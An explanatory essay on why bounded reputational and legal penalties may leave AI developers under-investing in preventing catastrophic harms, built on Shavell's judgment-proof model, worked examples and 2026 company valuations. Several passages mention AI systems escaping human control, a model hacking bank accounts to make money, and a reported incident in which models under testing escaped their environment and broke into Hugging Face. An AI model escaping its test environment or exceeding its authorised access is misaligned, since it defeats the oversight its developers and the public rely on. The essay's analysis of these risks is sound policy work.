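# Bounded reputational penalties and unbounded catastrophic harms from AI

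## What a reputation is worth and what a catastrophe is

A company's reputation is what customers, investors, staff and suppliers expect of it based on its record. Economists have long treated reputation as a partial substitute for law, because a firm that would lose business by selling shoddy or dangerous goods has a reason to behave well even where courts and inspectors can't reach it. The idea also applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and would probably lose some after a serious accident. If that were enough to make them careful, governments would have much less need to regulate them.

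Whether the risk to its reputation is enough to keep an AI developer careful depends on the size and timing of the harm. A firm cannot lose more than it is worth, but an accident with a powerful AI system could cause other people far greater losses. The worst accidents may also be so rare, or so slow to show, that a careless developer looks like a careful one for years.

### Reputation as a bargain over time

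The standard account comes from the economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, and that managers want only to make money and place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot check some qualities, such as the taste of a hamburger or how quietly an appliance runs, until they have paid. A firm can therefore make the cheap version, sell it at the price of the good one and keep the difference. It can do this only once, because by the next round of purchases every buyer has heard and nobody trusts the firm's promises again.

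Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing every customer does not keep a firm honest in a perfectly competitive market. The price there falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing extra on its future sales and gives up nothing by losing them. It will therefore always cheat. Buyers can work this out too, and they will pay only for the lowest quality.

A price premium gives a firm a reason not to cheat on quality. Customers pay somewhat more than the good version costs to make, and the firm collects a stream of extra profit that stops if it cheats. The firm keeps quality up as long as that stream, discounted to its value today, is larger than the one-time gain from cheating. If the premium brings in $1 million a year forever and the interest rate is 5%, the stream is worth $20 million today, and the firm will turn down any chance to cheat that yields less than that.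 Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith noticed something similar in 1776, when he wrote that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers in other trades because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

On this account, a good reputation is worth only the future profit it brings in. *Firm value*, written V, is the firm's net assets plus the discounted value of its future profits, which is everything the owners could lose if the firm ceased to exist. The *reputational penalty* is the future profit a firm loses because customers, investors, staff or suppliers trust it less. Fines and damages are separate from this penalty but come out of the same V, so a firm that has already lost all its customers and sold its assets has nothing left for a court to take.

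### The bargain as one inequality

Unlike a firm that sells bad-tasting hamburgers, a firm that skimps on safety usually gets away with it, because most of the time nothing goes wrong. Rob and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Product Quality, Reputation and Turnover*, studied a version of the bargain with this feature. Two rival firms each decide how much to invest in quality, but the quality customers receive also depends on luck, so customers can't be sure how much a firm invested. They discipline the firms by switching to the rival whenever the result is bad enough. The firm they leave loses market share, cuts its price and falls in stock-market value. Skimping therefore makes punishment more likely but not certain.

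*Care* is what a firm spends to make an accident less likely or less severe. For an AI developer that includes testing a model before release, securing it against theft and watching what it does in use. The bargain then fits on one line. A firm that looks only to its own money takes care only if

s < Δp × L

where s is the money it saves by skimping, Δp is the added chance of failure that skimping brings, and L is the value the firm would lose if the failure happened. L is mostly reputational penalty in the cases considered here, and it can never be larger than V.

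A hypothetical developer worth $10 billion sells an assistant that sometimes deletes customers' files. Spending $50 million a year on extra testing would cut the chance of a bad, well-publicised episode from 30% a year to 5%. Such an episode would cost the firm $1 billion in lost customers. Skipping the extra testing would therefore save $50 million a year but add $250 million a year in expected losses (25% of $1 billion), so the firm tests. Testing would still be worthwhile if an episode cost only $300 million, or 3% of the firm's value.

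Suppose the same firm could spend another $50 million a year to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would destroy the company, so L is the whole $10 billion. Skimping adds 0.0009 to the annual chance of catastrophe, which makes the added expected loss 0.0009 × $10 billion, or $9 million a year. That is less than the $50 million the firm saves, so it skimps even though it could lose the whole company.

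If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, counting everyone, the same 0.0009 added chance comes to $900 million of expected harm a year, which $50 million would have prevented. A firm that had to bear the full harm would spend the money. The inequality therefore fails because the small added chance is multiplied by a loss capped at V, even though the harm is not capped. Rarity alone would not make it fail.

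These numbers are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. A firm worth more than about $56 billion would pay for this particular measure, and the largest AI developers are worth far more than that. But such a firm can still reject more expensive measures that would be worth their cost to everyone affected. A firm worth $100 billion would spend up to $90 million a year to remove the risk, when spending up to $900 million would be justified by the harm avoided. The legal scholar Steven Shavell worked out the general case, in which a firm chooses how much care to take rather than whether to take it.

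### Who bears the rest

One limit of reputational penalties is that the people harmed may not be the firm's customers. In Klein and Leffler's market, a cheated customer can punish the firm by shopping elsewhere. *Third-party harm* is harm to people who do not trade with the firm. If an AI system attacks the grid and a hospital loses power, the patients may not be customers of the AI company, in which case they cannot punish it by leaving. Customers might still leave out of anger or fear that they are next, so the reputational penalty for third-party harm need not be zero, but it depends on the reactions of people who were not harmed themselves.

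*Limited liability* is the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company does $1 trillion of damage, an investor who put in $1 million loses only that $1 million. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes, so even a very large company is judgment-proof if the damages are large enough. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no single AI company could pay for a sufficiently bad catastrophe. In effect, the company is liable only for what it can pay, and the victims bear the rest.

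Reputation need not work alone, because people can also sue. Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2016), in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, found that punishing firms through the market is itself costly and that liability law lowers this cost, so law and reputation are complements as well as substitutes. This helps with moderate harms, but much less with harms larger than V, because a lawsuit and a customer boycott both draw on the same money.

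A small chance of a very large loss is called a *tail risk*, and it is hard to detect from a firm's results. In 999 years out of 1,000, the hypothetical developer that skimps on catastrophe prevention ends the year $50 million better off, with nothing visibly wrong.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a legal one already exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It applies to a "catastrophic risk" that is foreseeable and material, and to which the developer's work on a model would materially contribute. The harm must come from a single incident and must be one of the following:

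- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property (intangible property counts)

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight; doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

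Other governments define catastrophic risk in similar ways. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Union's code of practice covers mostly the same risks and adds harmful manipulation.

Most of the worry is about three kinds of event. The first is an attack that disables infrastructure such as power grids or financial networks, carried out by someone using an AI system or by the system unprompted. The second is an engineered pandemic, in which a model helps a malicious person make and release a pathogen. The third is a system acting outside human control, pursuing an aim that nobody gave it or an ordinary aim by harmful means. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a modest example in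 which a user tells a model to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. It also describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines.

That second example now looks less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. An event like this is a *near miss*, a failure that did little harm but could have done much more, and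 it does not count as a catastrophe under California's definition.

The California threshold is also low compared with what a large developer could pay. A company worth tens of billions of dollars could pay $1 billion in damages and stay in business, so the threat of lawsuits and lost customers may deter harms of that size reasonably well. Much larger harms are harder to deter. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman suggests that an AI system could help someone cause more damage than either.

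"Unbounded" harm here means harm that the firm's wealth does not limit. For example, the damage from a released pathogen depends on how it spreads and how deadly it is, and would be the same whether the company behind the model was worth $1 billion or $1 trillion. The harm is still finite, because there are only so many people and so much property in the world. In the extreme case of human extinction, no customers would be left to withdraw their business.

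### The argument in two parts

The case against relying on reputation starts with the fact that the penalty cannot exceed V, however large the harm. Once the harm passes V, the firm has no further financial reason to prevent it from growing. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about lawsuits, arguing that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to guard properly against harms that exceed its capitalization. They suggest regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

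The penalty is also late and uncertain. Klein and Leffler assume that all customers know about the cheating by the next period and never forget it. If news of the cheating spreads imperfectly, customers forget, or new and uninformed customers keep arriving, cheating becomes more profitable and it takes a larger premium to keep the firm honest. With catastrophic risk, customers may have nothing to learn about until the catastrophe happens, and even then people may struggle to trace it to its source. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They also observe that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach judgment.

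Either problem could exist without the other. Even perfectly informed customers could take no more than V from a firm, and a firm rich enough to pay for anything could still discount a penalty that might come in ten years or never. When both problems are present, they compound. The $100 billion developer from earlier would have paid $50 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $90 million. If the loss were ten years away, the interest rate were 5%, and the public had an even chance of tracing the catastrophe to the company, the expected loss would shrink to about $28 million. That is less than the $50 million, so the firm would go back to skimping.

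## Why a firm ignores harm beyond its own value

The developer in the earlier examples could either pay for extra testing or skip it. In practice, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, and each additional million dollars usually buys less safety than the one before. The economic theory of accidents is largely about how much the firm will spend. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will spend roughly the right amount, but it will spend too little if the harm exceeds what it can pay.

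### Shavell's model

The standard treatment comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer, who may be a person or a company, chooses a level of care x, measured in money. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less and less. An accident does harm h to other people, who can do nothing to prevent it. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

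x + p(x)h

Efficient care is the x that minimizes this sum. At that point, one more dollar of care reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar. Spending more on care is worthwhile below that point, where each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm, but not above it, where each extra dollar prevents less.

Suppose the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, whether or not they were at fault, a rule that lawyers call *strict liability*. An injurer rich enough to pay h faces the same sum as society and chooses efficient care. An injurer whose assets y are smaller than h can pay only y, and so minimises a different sum:

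x + p(x)y

Once the harm h exceeds the injurer's assets y, its size no longer affects the injurer's decision. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Because the injurer can lose only y, they stop spending on care sooner than they would if they could lose h, and so take too little care. Shavell proves that care rises with assets and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

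Summers had already analysed this effect in a 1983 article, *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, using a simpler model in which injurers are indifferent to risk and cannot buy liability insurance. Shavell added insurance and treated whether to do something risky and how carefully to do it as separate decisions.

### Too much risky activity and too little insurance

An injurer goes ahead with an activity if its benefit b is larger than the costs the injurer expects to bear. For an injurer who can't pay in full, those costs are x + p(x)y, while the cost to everyone is x + p(x)h. Some activities therefore go ahead even though they do more expected harm than good. In Shavell's example, an electric company with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant only because it could never pay for an accident, which could cost billions.

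For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to train or release a model. Even a developer that tests its models well may release one that it would have held back if it had to bear the full risk. However, Shavell's b counts only what the injurer gains. Many users of an AI model would have paid more for it than they did, and a developer has no financial reason to count that surplus. This pushes towards too few releases. Shavell's model therefore shows that leaving out part of the harm makes developers more willing to release, but not whether they release too much overall.

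The same shortage of assets weakens the demand for insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of liability cover at a fair price, 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 that this person would never have had to pay. Shavell shows that an injurer in this position who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and that one who dislikes risk buys none if their assets are below a critical level. So the injurers least able to compensate their victims also have the least reason to insure, which is why economists often discuss making insurance compulsory.

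Voluntary insurance would not necessarily make an injurer careful. If the insurer can see how much care the injurer takes and sets the premium accordingly, an insured injurer takes efficient care. If the insurer can't see this, insurance weakens the injurer's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident.

### Why negligence gives sharper incentives

Under a *negligence* rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell assumes that courts set the required level at efficient care, x*. An injurer that meets this standard spends x* on care and owes nothing, however bad the accident. Falling short saves some money on care, but the injurer then risks losing everything it has.

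Under strict liability, a little more care only makes a payout less likely, whereas under negligence the last bit of care needed to meet the standard removes liability altogether. Some injurers who could not pay for the full harm will therefore take efficient care under negligence but too little under strict liability. Injurers with low enough assets will ignore the standard and behave as they would under strict liability.

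*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains the difference with two subsidies. An injurer who can't pay in full receives an implicit subsidy for carelessness, because the victims bear part of the cost. The negligence rule gives an opposing subsidy to careful injurers, who don't pay for the accidents they still cause. The two subsidies tend to offset each other.

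Under a negligence rule, a careful injurer pays nothing for the remaining harm, so even a very rich one may do too much of a risky activity. The rule also depends on how accurately courts judge what level of care is efficient. Courts have a great deal of experience judging care in driving, but very little judging how a developer should prevent a frontier AI model from helping someone build a pathogen. A standard set too low would let the developer escape liability while spending little on precautions.

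### From assets to firm value

Shavell's y is an injurer's current assets, but the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. This matters a lot for a technology company whose buildings, equipment and cash are worth much less than the business.

The economists Evans and Gilpatric added these lost profits to the model in 2017. The fullest account of their argument in the AI literature is by Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls the resulting incentive a "survival motive". The amount at stake becomes firm value V, and a firm that would lose everything in the accident minimises

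x + p(x)V

When h is larger than V, the firm takes more care than Shavell's original model would imply, but still less than the efficient amount.

Evans and Gilpatric's main finding, as Trout reports it, is that the effect of the survival motive depends on what is most likely to kill the firm. If lawsuits are the main threat, care can exceed the efficient level. Take a firm with $1 billion of assets and $4 billion of expected future profits, and suppose an accident would do $2 billion of harm. The firm can't pay $2 billion from its assets, so it goes bankrupt and its owners lose $5 billion. They will guard against a $2 billion accident as if it cost $5 billion. (This assumes the firm can't borrow against its future profits to pay the damages, in which case it would survive and lose much less.)

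If poor profits are the main threat to the firm's survival, the firm takes even less care than in Shavell's original model. Spending on care makes the firm more likely to run out of money this year, so each dollar of care costs the owners more than a dollar. The owners also give less weight to an accident because they may lose the firm before it happens.

Two assumptions limit how far this applies to AI developers. The first is that care brings in no revenue. Trout considers this reasonable for harm to outsiders, such as pollution, but not for products, where customers will pay for safety up to a point. The second is that the firm's profits cluster around one most likely outcome. Evans and Gilpatric recognise that this may not be true of a firm launching a major product, which may do very well or very badly with little in between. Such a firm's care can rise and fall irregularly as its assets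 grow. An AI developer that has staked much of its money on its next model is more like this firm than like a steady manufacturer.

The survival motive also can't close the gap for the largest harms. Owners take excessive care when their own loss would be larger than the harm, as in the $5 billion example, but their loss can't be larger once the harm exceeds V.

Evidence from pollution fits the part of the theory about poor profits. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 American firms that eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they exceeded their water pollution permits rose by 50%. After they filed, it fell back to its earlier level. Bad management alone would not easily explain that drop. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms have more spills when their cash flow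 falls. In two natural experiments they studied, where outside events changed firms' finances, spills also rose when money was short and fell when it was plentiful.

Banks seem to behave differently. Ben-David, a finance professor at Ohio State University, studied distressed banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 and found that they reduced their borrowing and their measurable risks. Banks exploiting their limited losses would have increased both. Regulation may explain some of this, as may the value of staying in business. So a firm in trouble does not always become reckless, though a lightly regulated one has fewer reasons to limit its risks.

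### Damages and reputation draw on one pool

Damages, D, and the reputational penalty, R, both come out of firm value. The owners' total loss L is therefore the smaller of D + R and V:

L = min(D + R, V)

The table applies this to a hypothetical firm worth $2 trillion. The second column shows what the lost trust would have cost the firm if it had owed no damages.

| Damages (D) | Reputational penalty (R) | Owners' total loss | Amount reputation adds to damages |
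|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | $100 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $500 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | Nothing |

Once damages alone would wipe out the firm's value, its owners have nothing more to lose from customers leaving, so the public's reaction doesn't change their financial incentive.

Reputational penalties matter much more where the courts do little. If the victims cannot prove their case, D may be close to zero and R may be the only penalty. Even then, R is capped somewhat below V, because customers can take away a firm's future profits but not the cash and buildings it already has.

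For small accidents, the two penalties together can be larger than the harm. If the first accident in the table did $50 billion of harm and the firm paid for all of it, the owners would lose another $100 billion in trust. Some of that is not a loss to society, because rivals pick up the departing customers. The firm may therefore take more care than is efficient to prevent accidents it could easily pay for, but too little to prevent one that would destroy it.

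The ceiling also affects what kind of care a firm takes. Some precautions make an accident less likely, and others make it less severe. In Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's example of a ship, better navigation equipment prevents wrecks, and lifeboats save people after a wreck. In their model, an owner whose liability already exceeds its assets spends nothing on lifeboats, because a wreck costs the owner the same with or without them.

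An AI developer might be able to build a system that quickly shuts down every copy of a model if something goes wrong. Suppose the system costs $500 million, the developer is worth $2 trillion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. If the system would cut the harm from $20 trillion to $4 trillion, it would reduce the expected harm by $16 billion. But the developer would lose its full $2 trillion value in a catastrophe with or without the system, so it has no financial reason to build it.

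The answer changes if the system would bring the harm well below V. Suppose it would cut the harm to $500 billion, and the developer would lose the same amount. The developer's expected loss would then fall from $2 billion to $500 million, which saves more than the system costs. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prove that when precautions affect only the severity of an accident, the injurer takes either efficient care or none. It takes efficient care only if staying solvent is cheaper than taking no care and losing everything in an accident. They expect real cases to be less clear-cut, since nobody has perfect control over how bad an accident will be.

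### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the gap in care can be. A developer is worth V = $2 trillion, and a catastrophe with its new model would do h = $20 trillion of harm and destroy the company. The chance of that happening at some point in the model's life is

p(x) = 0.05·e^(−0.5x)

where x is spending on care in billions of dollars. With no care the chance is 5%. Each extra $1 billion cuts the remaining risk by about 39%, so the first billion brings it down to about 3%, the second to about 1.8%, and so on.

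Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. In billions of dollars, that is x + 1,000·e^(−0.5x). The sum is smallest when another dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which means

500·e^(−0.5x) = 1

and so x = 2·ln(500), or about $12.4 billion. The developer puts V in place of h and minimises x + 100·e^(−0.5x). It stops when 50·e^(−0.5x) = 1, at x = 2·ln(50), or about $7.8 billion.

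The developer therefore spends a little under two-thirds of the efficient amount on care. This shortfall raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.1% and the expected harm from $2 billion to $20 billion. Spending another $4.6 billion on care would have avoided $18 billion of expected harm.

The same numbers also show why a developer engages in too much risky activity. The developer spends $7.8 billion on care and faces $2 billion in expected losses, so it will release the model if it expects to earn more than $9.8 billion. At that level of care, the full cost is about $27.8 billion. The developer would therefore release a model that would earn it $11 billion, even though the model would need to bring users another $16.8 billion of benefit to be worth the risk.

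Changing the developer's value while leaving the harm at $20 trillion gives the following results.

| Firm value | Spending on care | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | 5% | $1 trillion |
| $200 billion | $3.2 billion | 1% | $200 billion |
| $2 trillion | $7.8 billion | 0.1% | $20 billion |
| $5 trillion | $9.7 billion | 0.04% | $8 billion |
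| $20 trillion | $12.4 billion | 0.01% | $2 billion |

A more valuable firm is much safer here because it has more to lose. Once a firm is valuable enough to gain from spending on care, doubling its value halves the remaining risk. This favours large developers, and how much depends on their value relative to the harm they could do. The $30 billion firm spends nothing on care because the first dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only 75 cents, although that dollar would prevent $500 of expected harm.

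### The general result

The tenfold gap in risk is the same as the ratio of the harm to the firm's value, $20 trillion to $2 trillion. This follows from the form of p(x). Write the probability as

p(x) = a·e^(−kx)

where a is the risk with no care and k measures how quickly care reduces it. One more unit of care lowers the probability by k·p(x). The firm stops when that reduction, multiplied by V, equals the unit it costs, so k·p(x)·V = 1. The remaining risk is therefore 1/(kV). By the same reasoning, the efficient remaining risk is 1/(kh). Dividing one by the other gives

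remaining risk ÷ efficient risk = h/V

A firm that could do 10 times as much harm as it is worth leaves 10 times the efficient level of risk, and one that could do 100 times as much leaves 100 times that level. The starting risk a doesn't affect this ratio, as long as V is large enough for the firm to take some care. The shortfall in spending, ln(h/V)/k, grows more slowly than the excess risk, so a firm can spend a large share of the efficient amount and still leave far too much risk.

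This result depends on the exponential form, in which every extra $1 billion removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Safety spending may not work that way. If p(x) were 0.05/(1 + x), later billions would reduce the risk much less. The developer would then spend $9 billion and leave a risk of 0.5%, while efficient care would cost $30.6 billion and leave a risk of about 0.16%. The developer's remaining risk would be too high by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of h/V, and the gap in spending would be far larger than under the exponential form. If safety comes in large blocks that a firm must buy whole or not at all, as in the earlier yes-or-no examples, the excess risk depends on the blocks rather than on a simple ratio.

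A narrower version of the result holds for any smooth curve p(x). When the firm stops spending on care, its last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar and total expected harm by h/V dollars. In the example, the developer turns down a precaution that would prevent $10 of expected harm for each further dollar spent. Nobody knows the true shape of p(x) for an advanced AI system, so this version is probably safer to rely on.

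A negligence rule can induce much more care than strict liability from a developer that could pay for a large part of the harm, but it would not change the care taken by the $2 trillion developer, which could pay for only a tenth. Meeting the standard would cost that developer $12.4 billion, while ignoring it would cost $9.8 billion, including expected losses. With the exponential form, a developer meets the standard only if V is at least h/e, or roughly 37% of the harm, which is about $7.4 trillion in the example. A developer worth $8 trillion would take fully efficient care under negligence but would spend only $10.6 billion under strict liability.

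### When limited assets lead to too much care

Limited assets do not always lead to too little care. Shavell treats care as effort, such as paying attention while driving, which does not reduce the injurer's assets. Companies mostly pay for care with money, and in 1990 the economist Beard showed that this can change the result. Victims can no longer claim money that the firm has spent on care. If the firm would have lost that money in an accident anyway, spending it on prevention costs the owners less than it appears to.

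Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version. A firm with assets A that spends x on care has only A − x left to lose, so it minimises

x + p(x)(A − x)

Each extra dollar a firm spends on care reduces what it would lose in an accident by a dollar. If p(x) is the chance of an accident when the firm spends x on care, that extra dollar effectively costs the owners 1 − p(x) dollars. When the chance of an accident is 50%, it costs them 50 cents.

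Suppose a firm has $10 million, and an accident would do $10 million of harm. Spending $1.5 million on a safety measure would cut the chance of the accident from 60% to 50%. The measure isn't worth its cost, because it avoids only $1 million of expected harm. The firm still buys it, because doing so lowers the firm's own expected loss from $6 million to $5.75 million. The second figure is the $1.5 million it spends plus a 50% chance of losing the remaining $8.5 million.

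In Miceli and Segerson's model, a firm takes more care as its assets grow, and may take more than is efficient. Its care falls to the efficient level once it has enough assets to pay for the harm in full. Under a negligence rule, the firm does not take more care than is efficient.

This matters little for unlikely catastrophes, as Trout also notes, because the discount on care is only as large as the probability of the accident. For the $2 trillion developer, with a remaining risk of 0.1%, a dollar of care costs 99.9 cents. Its spending on care also slightly reduces what it has left to lose. Including both effects in the worked example lowers its chosen spending on care by only about $6 million out of $7.8 billion.

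Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find another way that a firm can take too much care, which does not require a high chance of an accident. A shipowner that saves money on lifeboats has to pay more for each wreck, up to the limit of its assets, so it may spend more than the efficient amount on navigation. This happens only if good lifeboats would have brought the harm below what the owner can pay. If the harm would exceed V even with the best efforts to contain it, the firm spends too little on both prevention and containment. Most of the catastrophes discussed here are of that kind, if the higher estimates of their cost are right.

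### Shielding assets

Owners partly choose V, because they can arrange a company so that less of its wealth is within reach of the people it harms. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York taxis, which had 41% more accidents in the 1990s. A taxi owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, so when an injured pedestrian won in court there was often little left to collect. Owners of large fleets also split them into many small companies with two or three medallions each.

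The method works because lenders with *secured debt* have first claim on a particular asset, so they collect before accident victims do. In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 from the business. The business has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get $200. If the victims could collect before the lender, they would get $500. Securing the loan makes the entrepreneur $30 better off on average and the victims $30 worse off.

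Che and Spier also find that secured debt can make the entrepreneur more careful when the size of the loan is fixed. A lender who might lose the $300 would charge about 11% interest, which cuts the entrepreneur's loss in an accident from $200 to $167. Suppose that effort that costs $18 would lower the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. That effort saves the entrepreneur an average of $20 with the secured loan but only $16.70 with the riskier one, so the entrepreneur makes it only when the loan is secured.

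But the loan is rarely fixed. The entrepreneur can borrow another $200 against the future earnings and spend or hide the cash. An accident then costs the entrepreneur nothing, because the lender has a claim on everything left. Che and Spier conclude that owners will borrow too much and take too little care.

The $2 trillion developer could do something similar by borrowing $1 trillion against its data centres and other assets and paying the money out to shareholders, which would leave its owners with only $1 trillion to lose. Leaving interest aside, the developer's spending on care would fall from $7.8 billion to $6.4 billion, and the chance of catastrophe would double to 0.2%. The developer might find it harder to borrow against the profits it expects from loyal customers. A data centre would probably keep some value after a catastrophe, but those profits might be worth nothing, so lenders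 would be reluctant to accept them as security without charging for the risk or checking how careful the developer was.

Researchers disagree about whether lenders make firms safer. In Che and Spier's model, making lenders liable for the harm raises interest rates, which leaves the entrepreneur with less to lose and so less reason to take care. Bellon (2026), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, found that lenders facing more liability for environmental damage offered more expensive loans, but concluded that this gave firms a financial reason to behave more responsibly and that shorter loans may have helped lenders monitor them. The two are compatible if lenders can see how careful a borrower is. Lenders can then charge careful borrowers less, which strengthens the incentive for care, whereas a higher rate for every borrower weakens it.

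Companies can also put dangerous work into a subsidiary. Limited liability usually protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, just as it protects individual shareholders. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) tested how this protection affects the care companies take. They used *United States v. Bestfoods*, in which the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some regions already had a narrow rule, so Akey and Appel could compare plants where the law changed with plants where it did not.

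Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the other plants, without producing noticeably more. Their investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15–17%. The changes were concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's theory predicts. This is good evidence that a cap on losses makes firms less careful, although the harm was ordinary pollution and the effect was modest.

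When a subsidiary causes harm, a court may be unable to make the parent company pay damages, but customers can still stop buying from the parent if they know it owns the subsidiary. The parent then risks its own future profits as well as the subsidiary's assets. A subsidiary therefore protects a company with a famous name less than one the public has never heard of.

Hiring someone else to do the dangerous work can also backfire. *Liability and organizational choice* examines the oil industry after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill, when liability for spills increased. Oil companies gave less of the risky work to small contractors with little to lose, whereas they would be expected to give them more if their main concern had been shielding assets. The proposed explanation is that contractors close to insolvency take poor care and cause more accidents, and that the companies hiring them could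 bear enough of the cost to outweigh their savings.

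## How much AI developers and their owners could lose, against the harm they could do

The $2 trillion developer in the worked example was invented, but several real ones are now worth about that much. How much the ceiling matters in practice depends on the actual sizes of V and h, and on whether the people who run these companies have more to lose than the company.

### What the largest developers are worth

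Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). By the end of the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion and SpaceX about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, which PitchBook (2026) describes as one of its divisions. OpenAI is still private. It raised money earlier in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

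Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was already worth trillions in 2025. ABC News reported that Apple was the most valuable company on the stock market, at $5.1 trillion, so that figure can serve as an upper limit on Alphabet's value.

Market value is a reasonable first estimate of V, because a share price is what investors will pay for a share of a company's assets and future profits after its debts. But it is noisy. Anthropic's shares traded above $110 on December 1, up from about $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That rise increased the estimate of V by roughly half a trillion dollars.

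For Alphabet and SpaceX, V also includes large businesses that have little to do with frontier AI. A court could perhaps make them pay damages out of revenue from search advertising or rocket launches, but customers who stop trusting xAI's chatbot may still buy launches from SpaceX. The reputational penalty for an AI accident is therefore likely to be a smaller share of V at these companies than at Anthropic, which sells little besides AI.

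A firm that fears running out of money also tends to spend less on care. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes most of the loss to an accounting revaluation caused by the company's rising share price, and notes that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. If money worries are making either company less careful, it is more likely to be OpenAI.

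### A $20 billion loss

In 2025 Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asked whether the main developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which is about the most that private insurers would cover for one company. The largest policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, pay out a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

Trout found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but plausible that startups such as Mistral and Cohere would be. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money from investors, but the investors might have panicked and tried to sell.

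Valuations have risen a great deal since then.

| Developer | Value in Trout's 2025 figures | Value in November 2026 | $20 billion as a share of value, 2025 | $20 billion as a share of value, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | $1.75 trillion | 33% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $1.25 trillion | 7% | 1.6% |
| xAI | $80 billion | $1.95 trillion (all of SpaceX) | 25% | 1.0% |

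Trout's question would have a much more reassuring answer today for Anthropic and OpenAI, which weighs heavily against the view that AI developers are generally judgment-proof. A developer that caused $20 billion of harm could pay for all of it and would probably lose customers as well, so its owners have a strong financial reason to prevent accidents of that size.

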